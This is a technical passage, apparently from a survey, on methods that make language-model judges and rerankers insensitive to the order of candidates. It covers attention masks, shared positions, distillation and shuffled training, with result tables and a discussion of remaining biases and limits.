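*DeciForm* (2026) points out that sorting makes any model invariant to the order of its input. Sorting makes results repeatable, but it doesn't make them fair. A developer could sort job applicants by surname before every call, so that the model always saw the same prompt. If the model favours the first résumé, Adams would have the advantage over Smith every time. A random draw would give Smith a chance of the first slot.

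### Keeping the candidates apart

Another approach gives all the candidates the same position and stops them from drawing on each other directly. Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, change the position encoding so that the words of every candidate count up from the same number. If a question takes up positions 0 to 5, each candidate starts at position 6. They also replace causal attention with this mask, shown here for three candidates:

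| When the model processes | Question | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| A | ✓ | ✓ | – | – |
| B | ✓ | – | ✓ | – |
| C | ✓ | – | – | ✓ |
| The model's answer | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

A tick means the model can use the text in that column when it processes the text in that row. As it writes the answer, the model can also use the words it has already written.

The model needs the mask as well as the shared positions. Suppose the candidates are "Paris is great" and "London is awful". Both adjectives have the same position, so a model that attends to everything equally could not match each adjective to its city. The mask ties "great" to "Paris" by preventing both words from attending to the London sentence.

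Some information can still pass between candidates through the question. The question draws on C in one layer, and A can draw on the question in the next. This route is the same for every candidate, so the model is still invariant to order. *DeciForm*, which aims for complete separation, blocks the route by stopping the question from drawing on the candidates.

Egressy and Stühmer fine-tuned five small models on each of four sets of multiple-choice questions. The table shows accuracy on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, in 24 of the 120 possible orders.

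| Model | Ordinary, average over orders | Ordinary, right in every order | Ordinary, majority vote over orders | Set-LLM, one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 77.9% | 68.5% | 78.7% | 80.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 85.5% | 79.1% | 85.8% | 84.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 74.5% | 64.2% | 75.5% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.3% | 74.9% | 81.6% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.0% | 77.9% | 84.1% | 85.3% |

Across the four sets of questions, one run of Set-LLM beat the majority vote in 16 of 20 comparisons. The method needs fine-tuning, which took one to four hours on a single powerful chip for each model and set of questions. It also needs 32-bit numbers when it answers, because rounding errors in a shorter format can add up differently in different orders, and using 32-bit numbers makes it slower.

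These tests cover only multiple-choice questions. Egressy and Stühmer argue that answering such questions resembles picking the best of several answers, but a judge often has to compare texts with no single right answer. Set-LLM's judgments on such a task would still not depend on the order of the texts, but they might be less accurate.

Fine-tuning seems to be essential when attention between candidates is blocked. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (2024) introduced a similar change, called Set-Based Prompting, for models that haven't been fine-tuned for it, and predicted some loss of quality. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, the loss was large. With Llama-3.1-8B and 30 documents, the modified model's accuracy was 14.1% wherever the right document was placed, while the ordinary model's accuracy never fell below 51%. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*,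 report that training a model on prompts in this format significantly improves its accuracy.

### Ranking a whole list in one pass

Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *One Pass, Any Order*, apply a stricter version of the separation to long lists. Their model, InvariRank, ranks films or books for a user. Each item can draw only on itself and on the shared context, which contains the instructions and the user's history. Its score is therefore

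score of item i = g(context, item i)

This score comes from the average probability the model gives to the words of the item's description, so the model doesn't have to write out a ranking.

Bito and colleagues compared InvariRank with ordinary fine-tuning of the same models, using lists of 25 items. The table gives Kendall's tau between rankings produced from different input orders. It also gives ranking quality, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant items are ranked near the top.

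| Model and items | Tau, ordinary | Tau, InvariRank | Quality, ordinary | Quality, InvariRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, films | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.849 | 0.817 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, books | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.411 | 0.387 |
| Mistral-7B, films | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.870 | 0.852 |
| Mistral-7B, books | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.462 | 0.417 |

When Llama judged films, shuffling the list flipped about 17 of the 300 pairs after ordinary fine-tuning and about 2 with InvariRank. The flips that remain with InvariRank probably come from rounding. According to *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which uses a similar design for models that read images, the design should remove the bias only in exact arithmetic.

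Making order irrelevant lowered ranking quality by 2% to 10%. Bito and colleagues suggest this is because InvariRank can't compare items with each other. As the formula shows, an item would get the same score if it were alone in the prompt. InvariRank therefore does pointwise judging, but in a single call, so it processes the user's history once instead of 25 times. Training does compare items, because it rewards the model for scoring relevant items above irrelevant ones.

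Amit found no such loss on a different task, in which a model picks a software agent's next action from a list. Shuffling the list changed between 7% and 18% of choices before the candidates were separated, and about 1% or less after. Separating them also raised accuracy slightly for all three small models tested. Each result comes from one training run, and ordinary attention still did better on some long lists.

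Both studies tested each change on its own, and separating the candidates mattered far more than giving them shared positions. In InvariRank, tau was 0.92 with the mask alone and 0.54 with shared positions alone. In one of Amit's models, shared positions alone increased the share of changed choices from 8.3% to 12.2%.

### Passing summaries between candidates

A model can also let candidates interact in a limited way. In *Set-Encoder*, Schlatt, Fröbe and colleagues (2024) built a small reranker for search results that processes each passage separately but adds a special token to each. This token can summarize its passage, and all the other passages can draw on it. Every summary token has the same position, so the model gets no information about the order of the passages.

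Set-Encoder's ranking quality was the same whether passages arrived sorted from best to worst, from worst to best or at random. Rerankers based on GPT-4o lost much of their quality when the best passages came last. Set-Encoder also ranked 100 passages in 0.22 seconds, while RankZephyr, a much larger language model, took 24 seconds.

The channel between passages was unnecessary for ordinary search. A pointwise model of the same size did better in two of four tests and worse in the other two. Schlatt and colleagues think this is partly because the human assessors judged each passage on its own, so comparing passages could add little.

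They therefore added a task that does require comparison, in which the model must rank only one of several near-identical passages highly. Set-Encoder scored 0.821 and 0.803 on two sets of queries, compared with 0.785 and 0.753 for the pointwise model, but neither difference was statistically significant. Set-Encoder first needed training in spotting duplicates, because training on relevance alone had not taught it to use the summaries.

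The same distinction should matter for LLM judges. A judge should be able to check the grammar of each essay separately, but it has to compare research proposals to choose five that don't overlap.

### Training a model to depend less on order

An ordinary model can also be trained to give similar verdicts whatever the order of the candidates. Liusie and colleagues did this by distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to copy a larger "teacher". They averaged the teacher's probabilities over all orders, then trained the student to predict that average from a single order.

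The table shows how often each model agreed with human judges on which of two summaries was better. The teacher was FlanT5-11B, and the student, DeBERTa-large, is about 33 times smaller.

| Quality judged | Teacher, one order | Teacher, both orders averaged | Student, one order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 61.6% | 68.9% | 65.1% |
| Consistency with the source | 70.5% | 79.7% | 71.5% |
| Fluency | 55.6% | 61.4% | 64.9% |

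The student beat the teacher's single verdicts on all three qualities. Its probabilities differed by 0.03 to 0.04 between orders, compared with about 0.4 for the teacher's.

The student did poorly on reading comprehension, scoring 47.9% compared with the teacher's 61.2% with one order. A second kind of student, which takes one of the teacher's answers as a hint and corrects it, scored 68.1%. That is close to the teacher's average over all orders, but this student's probabilities still differed by 0.25 between orders.

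Random shuffling during fine-tuning is simpler, and Qiao and colleagues measured how much it helps. They trained versions of a search reranker and tested each on ten datasets, with passages either sorted by a search engine or shuffled. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Training | Sorted passages | Shuffled passages |
|---|---|---|
| No shuffling | 50.2 | 40.3 |
| Random shuffling | 51.6 | 49.8 |
| Balanced positions | 51.9 | 51.9 |
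| Weighting, without balanced positions | 52.5 | 51.9 |
| Balanced positions and weighting | 52.4 | 52.0 |

Random shuffling removed most of the drop. Balancing the positions, so that each passage appears in many different parts of the list, removed the rest on average.

The weighting method first estimates the position bias of an existing reranker. Qiao and colleagues gave such a model 3,000 lists of 20 passages, each in ten orders, and counted how often a passage in each input slot ended up at each rank. Training then compares passages two at a time, and each comparison counts in proportion to

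1 / (frequency of the first passage's move × frequency of the second passage's move)

If passages in slot 1 are ranked first five times as often as passages in slot 20, a comparison won by a passage from slot 20 counts five times as much as one won by a passage from slot 1, other things being equal. But using weighting and balancing together worked barely better than using either alone.

None of these trained models is exactly invariant to order. Averaging over several orders still slightly improved Qiao and colleagues' best reranker, so order must have affected its output.

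### What can still go wrong

An order-invariant judge can still change its verdict on a candidate when the rivals change. In the example with qualities of 7, 6 and 9, the first candidate scores −0.33. If the 9 is removed, the average falls to 6.5 and the same candidate scores +0.5. PINE, Set-LLM and Set-Encoder all let rivals influence a verdict, so they would not necessarily give a consistent grade to the science answer that Qwen3-4B graded "correct" alone and "partially correct" in some batches. InvariRank would give such an answer the same score whichever candidates appeared with it, because it does not compare candidates.

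Order can also return when the model writes its answer. In batch scoring, a model could process the candidates symmetrically and still write the verdict on c0 first, and that verdict could influence the next one. Labels also cause a problem if the first candidate is always c0, because a shuffle then changes the candidates' labels and the model no longer has the same set of texts. Egressy and Stühmer removed the numbers from one set of answer options for this reason. InvariRank and Set-Encoder avoid both problems by computing a separate score for each candidate instead of writing out a list.

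A judge that ignores the order of candidates can still have other biases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that LLM judges prefer longer answers even when the extra text is irrelevant or repetitive. An invariant judge with this bias would prefer the longer answers in every order. While designing PINE, Wang and colleagues found that adding up the attention a candidate received without dividing by its length turned the model's position bias into a length bias. The order of the scores in a marking guide can also bias a judge, as *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* found for judges that saw only one text.

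The order of some lists matters. "None of the above" makes sense only as the last option, and successive drafts of an essay have to stay in sequence. On exam questions that included such options, RoToR lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy from 65.5% to 62.8%. Yoon and colleagues recovered the loss by running both the ordinary and the invariant model and generally taking the more confident answer. But accuracy then depended on order again, at 68.5% in the original order and 65.1% in reverse.

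Invariance also stops developers from spotting an unreliable judge by swapping the answers and checking whether its verdict changes. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the two answers in 1,120 pairs and found that the verdicts contradicted each other in 25% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama-3-8B. An invariant judge never contradicts itself after a swap, however bad it is, so developers can find its mistakes only by comparing its verdicts with human verdicts or known answers.

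Most developers can't use these designs with the strongest models. Changing the attention mask or position encoding requires access to a model's internals, which companies that sell closed models don't provide. The experiments with rebuilt language models all used open models, mostly small ones. Users of a closed model can still have it judge each candidate in a separate prompt, or average its judgments over several orders. They can also distil those averages into a small model, using only the closed model's answers. In Liusie and colleagues' reading comprehension test, 32 sampled answers per question were enough to train the correcting student.
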